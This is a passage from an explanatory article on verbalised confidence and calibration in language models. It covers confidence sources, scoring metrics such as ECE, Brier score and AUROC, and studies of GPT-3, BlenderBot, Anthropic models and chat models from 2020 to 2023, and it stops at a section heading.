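# Stated confidence in language models, and why it has been confined to short answers

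## What it means for a model to state its confidence

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. When it answers a question, it can also state how likely its answer is to be right, as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("fairly sure"). Researchers have studied these statements since about 2020, mainly because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, and a trustworthy figure beside each answer would help readers decide which ones to check.

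In an example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 is asked "What is 952 − 55?" and answers 897 with a stated confidence of 61%. The meaning of the 61% is clear because there is one answer, which a grader can mark right or wrong (it is right). Over many such questions, anyone can count how often the answers marked 61% are correct.

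Suppose a user asks for a paragraph-long biography of a little-known person, and then for the model's confidence in it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them, about seven per person. If each of seven claims has a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, then the model's confidence is 90% for a typical claim but 48% for the whole paragraph being free of error. Either figure would answer the user's request without identifying which of the seven claims is doubtful.

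A reply is short output if a grader judges it as one answer to one question, however long the reasoning before it. Ten pages of calculation that end in "897" are short output. Long-form output is a reply of a paragraph or more that makes several claims, each of which may be true or false. Researchers usually check it by extracting atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Some researchers use the terms differently. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) counted programming tasks and the school mathematics problems in GSM8k as long-form because they graded whole written solutions, though they conceded that GSM8k technically calls for a short answer. Each of those solutions gets a single verdict, so they are short output under the definition above. Nearly all work on stated confidence concerns short output,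 partly because it is much easier to grade.

### Four sources of confidence

The figure that a model writes is only one of several that researchers can attach to an answer.

Verbalised confidence is a probability, like the 61% above, or a phrase saying how certain the model is, which the model writes as part of its output. If the model uses words, the experimenter has to convert them to numbers before scoring them. Lin and colleagues assigned five words to five equal intervals and used the midpoints, so "medium" counted as 0.5.

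Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to each next piece of text, or token. Researchers read it from the model's internals, not from what the model writes about its own certainty. Because an answer usually has more than one token, they have to combine the probabilities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the standard method, which is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated given the question, the reasoning and the answer's earlier tokens. If the model has already reasoned its way to a wrong answer, it can give that answer a very high probability, because the reasoning makes other answers unlikely.

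Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a measure of a model's confidence that a proposed answer is correct. Their prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer, and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", which turns an open question into a choice between two labels. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the first option.

Self-consistency estimates a model's confidence from how often its sampled answers agree. If the experimenter asks the model the subtraction ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and seven replies are 897, the confidence is 70%. Agreement is easy to count when the replies are numbers, but harder when they are sentences, because someone has to decide which ones agree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two replies as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question. It uses a small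 classifier to judge this, which was right on 92.7% of hand-labelled cases in one trivia dataset. Measuring agreement catches errors that vary from sample to sample but misses those that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own related method.

The four can be combined, and papers sometimes use the same label for different things. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probabilities of the digits in the written confidence, while most papers use it for the probabilities of the answer. Its "self-consistency" score is the average verbalised confidence among the samples that gave the majority answer.

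### Uncertainty about wording and about fact

Lin and colleagues pointed out early on that token probability applies to a particular string of words, while the same fact can be worded in many ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The first two answers mean the same thing, so the model has put 0.9 on a single meaning. If "It's Paris" is replaced with "Rome", the numbers stay the same, but the probability is spread over three different cities. Someone who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell these cases apart. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases solves the problem for capital cities, but Lin and colleagues note that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

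The problem is worse for longer answers because the score is a product of token probabilities and shrinks with every token. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores about 0.12. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which does not shrink in this way, though Kuhn and colleagues remarked in 2023 that this step had little theoretical justification.

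*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang held each answer, its verbalised confidence and its grade fixed, and varied the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%. For verbalised confidence it was 70% throughout, so token probability ranked the answers worse than verbalised confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt.

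Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and asking for a short guess was enough to produce much of it. That fits the point about wording, since a bare question leaves a model free to begin a full sentence, but Kim and Kang's design does not isolate this cause. When they gave the models correct answers to rate, the stated confidence also depended on how the answer was written.

### What access each source needs

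Verbalised confidence needs only a prompt and one reply, so it works with any model that writes text. Self-consistency also needs only prompts, but it takes more computation. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the repeated runs as the main computational burden of such methods. Token probability and the original form of P(True) can be used only if the developer exposes the model's token probabilities, though *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a version of P(True) that instead asks the true-or-false question many times and counts how often the model replies "True".

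The internal probabilities of the strongest closed models have become hard to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates what each programming interface returns. OpenAI returned the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and none for GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it returns at most five, and only in some configurations. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the relevant request field as "ignored".

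Reasoning is one reason token probabilities can be hard to obtain. *VERDI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini returns them only when the user switches its reasoning off. More recently, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found that the interface of GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them altogether.

Anyone who wants a confidence from such a model must therefore ask for one or sample repeatedly. Do Rosario and Atef declined to substitute a stated confidence for a probability from the model's internals, arguing that the two do not estimate the same thing. Most of the literature, however, treats all four sources as estimates of one quantity, the chance that the answer is right, and compares them against the outcomes. That seems reasonable if every source refers to the same answer and the same grade, the condition Kim and Kang set for their own comparison.

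### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% is no evidence of bad calibration.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter groups the answers by confidence, often into ten bins, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (c − z)², where c is the stated probability and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. A paragraph with one false claim in seven has no such z,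 so it needs other metrics.

If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right, all ten fall in one bin with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.60, so the ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The sum is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.28. If the model had stated 60% each time, each right answer would have added 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

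It is no accident that 60% does better. Suppose that an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is smallest, at zero, when c = p.

The two scores in the example differ by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A scoring rule is called proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Proper scoring rules matter for training because a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts this idea to confidence written as text, where only certain values are available. For example, if the true chance is 0.667, the best output is "67%".

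A perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero because of the leftover term p(1 − p). To reach zero, the model would have to give 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and it is easy to exploit. If a model gets 60% of a set of questions right and states 60% confidence in every answer, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero. The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated on that set, but it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

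Such a model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 when the separation is perfect and 0.5, the level of chance, when a model gives every answer the same confidence, because every comparison is then a tie.

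The table scores four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right answers, 10% on the wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 95% on the right answers, 85% on the wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

ECE ranks the uninformative 60% above the 90%/10% pattern, even though almost any user would prefer the latter. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it gives the 90%/10% pattern the same score as the 95%/85% one, which would lead a user to trust wrong answers far too much. The Brier score ranks both pairs correctly, but it combines calibration and discrimination into one number and does not show which is poor. Papers therefore tend to report two or three of these scores together.

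Calibration scores are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on accuracy as well as on how a model assigns confidence. Suppose two models both write 90% beside every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30 and their Brier scores 0.13 and 0.33, although they assign confidence in exactly the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in real data. Across pairs of open models on five datasets, the larger the gap in accuracy, the larger the apparent gap in calibration (a correlation of −0.67). One of their remedies is to compare two models only on the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Under controls of this kind, many of the calibration advantages shrank, and often the model that had looked better calibrated scored worse. A lower ECE for a newer and more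 accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its stated confidence has become more informative.

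## Training models to say how sure they are, 2020–2022

### Prompting GPT-3 for a confidence

In mid-2020, OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 through an interface that let them run the model but not fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The web page *GPT 3* records experiments that the independent writer Gwern Branwen ran that June, all of which relied on the wording of the prompt. Branwen found, for instance, that telling GPT-3 not to answer nonsense questions could make it decline them and "show some understanding of its uncertainty".

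Branwen also tried this with trivia. According to Lin and colleagues, the prompt contained instructions and a few worked examples, and GPT-3 then stated its uncertainty about similar simple questions. The output was a short answer with one expression of certainty.

Branwen argued that a failed prompt proves little about what GPT-3 can do, because a better prompt might succeed. This is a good argument about whether a model knows a fact, but it helps less with calibration, because a few sensible-looking replies can't show that a model is calibrated. Researchers then mostly tried training, and returned to prompting without training in 2023, once chat models were available.

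### Matching a chatbot's tone to its accuracy

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot for casual conversation. They used a version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) because people had rated it the most engaging, although other versions answered questions better. They asked it questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection that lists accepted answers, without giving it any reference material.

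Human annotators judged whether each reply was correct and whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident. BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its replies. Only about 14% of those confident replies were correct.

BlenderBot's replies in this study were a sentence or two long, because its settings forced it to write at least 20 tokens. Each reply got a single verdict, and one that gave the right answer counted as correct even if it added something false. For example, when asked which city The White Stripes and Kid Rock come from, BlenderBot placed the band in Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock in Detroit, and the reply counted as correct.

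To bring tone into line with accuracy, Mielke and colleagues first trained a calibrator, a small separate network that takes BlenderBot's internal representations of the question and the reply and outputs a probability that the reply is right. They trained it on BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 TriviaQA questions, graded automatically by whether each reply contained an accepted answer. Its ECE on the test questions was 0.018, but BlenderBot was wrong so often that a calibrator that always output 5% would also have had a very low ECE. The calibrator put the chance of a right reply above 50% for only 28 of nearly 5,000 test questions. Its estimates for those 28 averaged 61%, and about half of the replies were right.

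The calibrator also did about as well when it had only the question. So did a separate language model that saw only the text, not BlenderBot's internals. Both results suggest that much of what the calibrator learned was which kinds of question BlenderBot tends to get wrong.

Next, they fine-tuned BlenderBot to respond to control tokens, markers in the input that specify a confident reply, a doubtful one or an admission of ignorance. In the first stage, the training examples paired questions with BlenderBot's own replies and a marker for the tone of each reply. This gave control over the tone but often changed the answer too. With the confident marker, only 57% of previously correct answers stayed correct. In the second stage, the input also included the original reply and a marker for whether the new answer should agree with it, which raised the figure to 88%. After this stage, annotators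 rated 96% of replies written with the confident marker as confident, and about 99% of those written with the doubtful marker as not confident.

In the finished system, BlenderBot gets the confident marker when the calibrator's estimate is above 0.375 and the doubtful marker when it is below. Mielke and colleagues chose this threshold using 1,000 of the test questions, which they excluded from the results. On the other 3,793, the share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while overall accuracy barely changed, at 5.1%.

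BlenderBot improved by sounding confident much less often. Its confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, of which 28 (38.9%) were right. At 5.1% accuracy it gave roughly 190 right replies in all, so it hedged on most of them. Some of the gain was possible without the calibrator. When Mielke and colleagues applied the doubtful marker to every question, the few replies that still sounded confident were right 22% of the time.

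Frogmouths, for example, are birds, but the original BlenderBot stated flatly that they are a type of amphisbaenia (a legless reptile) living in freshwater. The new version said it was not sure but thought a frogmouth was a freshwater fish. This is also wrong, but the stated doubt makes it less likely to mislead anyone.

### Teaching GPT-3 to write a percentage

In the BlenderBot system, a separate network estimated confidence and the chatbot only adjusted its tone to match, using two levels in practice. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues published an experiment in which a model wrote the estimate itself. They believed this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

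"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tested the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on a new test suite called CalibratedMath. The suite has 21 arithmetic tasks, including addition, rounding, remainders and prime numbers, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written (1000 or 1,000). Arithmetic suited the study because some sub-tasks are predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. GPT-3's difficulties also differ from people's, so it could not do well just by imitating how humans express doubt. For each question, GPT-3 gave one short answer, nearly always a whole number, and one statement of its confidence in that answer.

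For training, Lin and colleagues used the seven tasks based on addition and subtraction, which contain just over a hundred sub-tasks. They drew 100 questions from each sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers and labelled every answer with the share GPT-3 got right in that sub-task. This gave them about 10,000 examples, each made up of a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. For example, when asked for 7 less than 58, GPT-3 correctly answered 51, and the label was 44% because GPT-3 got 44% of the questions in that sub-task right. They kept the original answers fixed throughout and trained only the confidence, so better scores could not come from better arithmetic.

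Right and wrong answers within the same sub-task get the same label. A model that learned these labels perfectly would be calibrated on the training tasks but could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones within any sub-task. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem during training. After about 2,700 examples, GPT-3 kept getting closer to the labels, but its Brier score on individual questions levelled off or got worse, so they stopped training there. The labels also require a large supply of interchangeable questions with one gradeable answer each, which is not available for paragraphs of prose.

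Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed labels because OpenAI's interface made that easier. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, would have been more principled.

### Results on new kinds of arithmetic

They then tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions that differed from those in its training. The first set had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". These were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65%, compared with 21% in training, so a calibrated model had to state much higher confidence than was usual in training. The second set covered multiplication, division and related operations. These questions had one right answer each and were somewhat harder than the training tasks.

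Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with three alternatives. The first was the token probability of the answer, without any training. The second was a trained variant of P(True), in which they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after its answer and took the probability of "True". The third was a constant, the single probability that scored best on the training set. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

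| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

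On questions with several right answers, the stated percentages clearly beat token probability. This was partly because different right answers split the token probability between them, as paraphrases do. If a question asks for a prime, for example, each prime may get little probability even when the model is almost certain to name one. The probability of "True" and the constant don't have this problem, yet the stated percentages beat both by more than ten points.

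The result was reversed on multiplication and division, where token probability had a much better Brier score than the stated percentages. The percentages scored no better than the constant and had more than twice its ECE. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the constant should do well because these questions were only a little harder than the training questions.

The constant's Brier score and ECE depend only on its value and on GPT-3's accuracy, and together they imply that GPT-3 got about 58% of the first set right and 18% of the second. Stating the set's accuracy as the confidence in every answer would have scored 24.4 on the first set and 14.6 on the second. GPT-3's stated percentages scored 22.0 and 15.5, which is slightly better on the first set and slightly worse on the second. GPT-3 had no information about the new accuracies, so this is evidence of generalisation, but the percentages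 would not have helped a user much in deciding which answers to check.

The choice of training tasks mattered too. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, the Brier score of the stated percentages on questions with several right answers worsened from 22.0 to 36.3, almost as bad as that of token probability. They attributed this to the training labels, which were rarely above 50% because GPT-3 was so poor at multiplication and division, while most of the test called for confidences above 50%.

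### What GPT-3 had learned

Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had just picked up a simple rule, such as stating low confidence when the numbers are long. They fitted a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, to the same labels. Its inputs were the number of digits, the operation and the number format, which they knew predicted difficulty for GPT-3. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 trained to state one of five labels instead of a percentage.

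GPT-3 had a Brier score of 12.7 on multiplication and division, against 17.7 for the regression. On questions with several right answers, the two were nearly tied at 29.0 and 29.7, although GPT-3's ECE was better (24.0 against 31.2). Lin and colleagues concluded that these heuristics could not fully explain GPT-3's performance. The conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it comes mainly from multiplication and division.

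They also considered whether GPT-3 had just learned to write out its token probabilities. Across the multiplication and division sub-tasks, the errors in its stated confidence were only moderately correlated with the errors in its token probabilities, so GPT-3 must have been using other information as well.

Lin and colleagues first used five confidence labels, "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then replaced them with "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so the published scores for words are in fact scores for names. GPT-3 evidently gained nothing from the ordinary meaning of "low" or "high" and learned from the examples what each label stood for. Percentages may have worked similarly, since the fine-tuned model seemed to write a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training. This doesn't make the confidence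 less accurate, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-3 uses everyday expressions of doubt as people do.

Fine-tuning was not essential. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 unchanged, putting examples from the training set in the prompt, with a new random selection for each question. Calibration was visibly better with 25 examples, and with 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples cannot cover even half of the training sub-tasks, let alone the test tasks, so GPT-3 had little chance to learn from scratch what makes a question hard. Lin and colleagues suggested that it already had internal features related to whether an answer is right, and that it learned from the examples how to use those features.

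They found some support for this in GPT-3's embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. A simple linear classifier could partly separate right answers from wrong ones using only the embeddings, though they called this evidence tentative. The test with 50 examples also has a weakness as a test of verbalised confidence, because its score used an average of the five most likely confidence tokens, weighted by probability, rather than the one GPT-3 would have written.

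All of this work concerned arithmetic in a single format. Lin and colleagues listed history, biology, chat, forecasting and long-form question answering among the things to try next.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

In July 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied the same problem, mostly using the model's internal probabilities. They used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration usually improved with model size.

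They also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards replies that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated. Raising the temperature setting, which spreads the probabilities more evenly across the options, largely fixed this on three tests, with the same value each time.

Choosing among given options is easier than judging whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the model rarely chose the new option when it was correct. They had more success with the true-or-false question used to compute P(True).

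They used it on the model's own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, passages with the last word missing, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Each answer got a single verdict, even when it was a whole program.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples largely corrected the calibration but improved AUROC less. A model's own answers may be especially hard for it to judge, because they were plausible enough for it to generate. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Still, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, and the gap widened with model size.

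Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) further by showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true. This helped considerably with short answers but less with mathematics solutions and programs, perhaps because two correct programs can look different, which makes agreement harder to spot.

### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

In the second half of the study, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To create the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The target was thus a success rate for that one question, which is much more specific than the sub-task accuracies in CalibratedMath.

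"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. The researchers considered having the model state this probability, in steps of ten percentage points, in reply to the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" They had hoped that a few examples would greatly improve the stated version on new kinds of task, but early experiments showed no major gain. They switched to a value head, an extra output that gives a number directly, so the P(IK) results do not involve stated confidence. They still thought the stated version was worth revisiting.

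The table shows how well P(IK) carried over between tasks for the largest model. The first pair of scores comes from training on trivia alone, and the second from training on the first four tasks listed. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Tested on | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
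|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results show that discrimination can transfer without calibration. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic. On passages with the last word missing, P(IK) was uniformly low. School mathematics is the best test of generalisation because it was the only task absent from both training sets. The broader training raised AUROC on that task from 0.624 to 0.752. The Brier scores for school mathematics are less informative because the model got most of the problems wrong, so a low estimate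 was nearly always safe.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used only bare questions. The model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

A high P(IK) might still mean only that a question is easy for any model, a doubt that also applies to BlenderBot's calibrator. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size trained on different data, using trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second model averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on the first model's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular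 model, but a difference of five to seven points is small for questions that one model gets right and the other does not.

Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they would ultimately like to train models to express calibrated confidence in long-form dialogue.

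## Asking chat models for a probability, 2023

### Why researchers began to ask directly

By 2023 the most widely used language models were chat assistants such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Most researchers could reach them only through interfaces that returned text without token probabilities, and fine-tuning them was expensive even where the developer allowed it. Researchers therefore could not use most of the methods from 2022. They could only ask a model directly for its confidence or sample its answers repeatedly.

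In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued that token probability was an imperfect guide anyway, because it mainly reflects how well each word follows from the ones before. In their example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", every word fits naturally, but the statement is false.

Chat models had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can distort the probabilities they assign to answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these match each answer's chance of being right. If raters reward right answers, a model that always gives the first answer is rewarded 60% of the time, while one that keeps choosing between them in those proportions is rewarded only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, even though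 its chance of being right is still 60%.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had largely corrected similar miscalibration by adjusting the temperature, but their method required access to the model's probabilities, which closed models no longer showed.

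### Guesses, probabilities and phrases

Tian and colleagues asked five chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2) to state their confidence in their answers, without training them to do so. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 graded each answer on whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

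Their simplest prompt asks for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. A two-turn version gets the guess first and asks for the probability in a second message. Either version can ask for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer. The idea of asking for several guesses comes from psychology experiments, which had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Another two-turn prompt tells the model to reason step by step before it guesses.

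Another prompt asks the model for a phrase instead of a number, chosen from a fixed list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues turned these phrases into numbers in two ways. The first used a social media survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase conveys. The second used the model's accuracy on the questions where it chose each phrase. For example, if GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions where it chose "Likely", then "Likely" counted as 0.55. They calculated these values on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth.

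In every prompt, Tian and colleagues asked the model for a guess that was "as short as possible; not a complete sentence, just the guess!", and in all but the reasoning prompt they forbade any other words. This made the reply easy to grade and left no doubt about what the probability referred to. They acknowledged that they had therefore studied only short-form question answering, mostly factual recall. They left longer text to future work and suggested that one might break it into short questions.

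They compared stated confidence with two confidences estimated by sampling. The main one was self-consistency over ten answers, which they described as the model's conditional probability, and the other was P(True). Their headline result, that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, is therefore based on a comparison with agreement among ten samples rather than with token probabilities.

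### Results for GPT-3.5

The table gives the ECE of GPT-3.5 for each source of confidence. Lower is better.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess, same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, two turns | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, two turns | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
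| Two guesses, same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, two turns | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Phrase, value from the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, value from held-out accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for four guesses in one reply cut the ECE by more than half on every dataset compared with self-consistency, from 0.140 to 0.054 on TriviaQA. Asking for one guess and its probability produced most of this gain on TriviaQA, lowering the ECE to 0.068. On the other two datasets, one guess helped only a little, and most of the gain came from the extra guesses. Step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration in any variant tested.

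Small changes in format could affect calibration a good deal. On TriviaQA, moving the probability for a single guess to a second message nearly doubled the ECE, but the same change made almost no difference with two or four guesses. Tian and colleagues listed this sensitivity as an open problem, and later studies found it in newer models too.

Self-consistency did much worse on TruthfulQA than on the other datasets, as expected, since it misses misconceptions that a model repeats across samples. GPT-3.5 used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other datasets, and GPT-4 did so even more. Stated confidence therefore carried some information that agreement between samples missed, but an ECE of 0.203 is still a large error.

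The figures in the last row are low because each phrase, such as "Likely", was given a value based on how often GPT-3.5 was right when it used that phrase on the same dataset. This makes the result close to calibrated by construction. On SciQ the mapping cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.064, but GPT-3.5 had not become any better at judging its own answers, and the paper's measure of how well confidence ranks the answers fell slightly. The method is useful to a developer who has a few hundred graded answers of the right kind, but it doesn't help a user who takes "likely" in its ordinary sense.

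### The other models, and another score

Tian and colleagues also reported Brier scores after rescaling each method's confidences with a single fitted parameter. The rescaling raises the probabilities to a common power, which removes much of any overall tendency to be too high or too low. The resulting score depends more on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The next table compares self-consistency with four guesses in one reply.

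| Model | TriviaQA ECE: samples | TriviaQA ECE: four guesses | TriviaQA Brier: samples | TriviaQA Brier: four guesses | TruthfulQA Brier: samples | TruthfulQA Brier: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.345 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.362 | 0.245 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.117 | 0.176 | 0.335 | 0.183 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.158 | 0.405 | 0.208 |
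| Llama 2 | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.182 | 0.396 | 0.237 |

On TriviaQA, asking for a probability had no clear advantage. The four-guess prompt gave a lower ECE for four of the five models, but self-consistency had a better Brier score for all five, narrowly for the GPT models and clearly for Claude 1 and Llama 2. The difference in Brier score may partly reflect accuracy, because the most common of ten sampled answers may differ from the answer the four-guess prompt produces. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did better throughout.

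Claude 1 was the weakest at stating its confidence. With one guess, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.265 on SciQ, against 0.216 from sampling, and on TruthfulQA the two were about equal. Llama 2's results show that ECE can make a method look better than it is. On TriviaQA, its ECE more than halved with four guesses, but its Brier score got worse. Tian and colleagues called the results for Llama 2 mixed. They asked what makes some models better at stating confidence than others, but could not investigate because the makers of the closed models had published few details of their training.

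### Confidence between 80% and 100%

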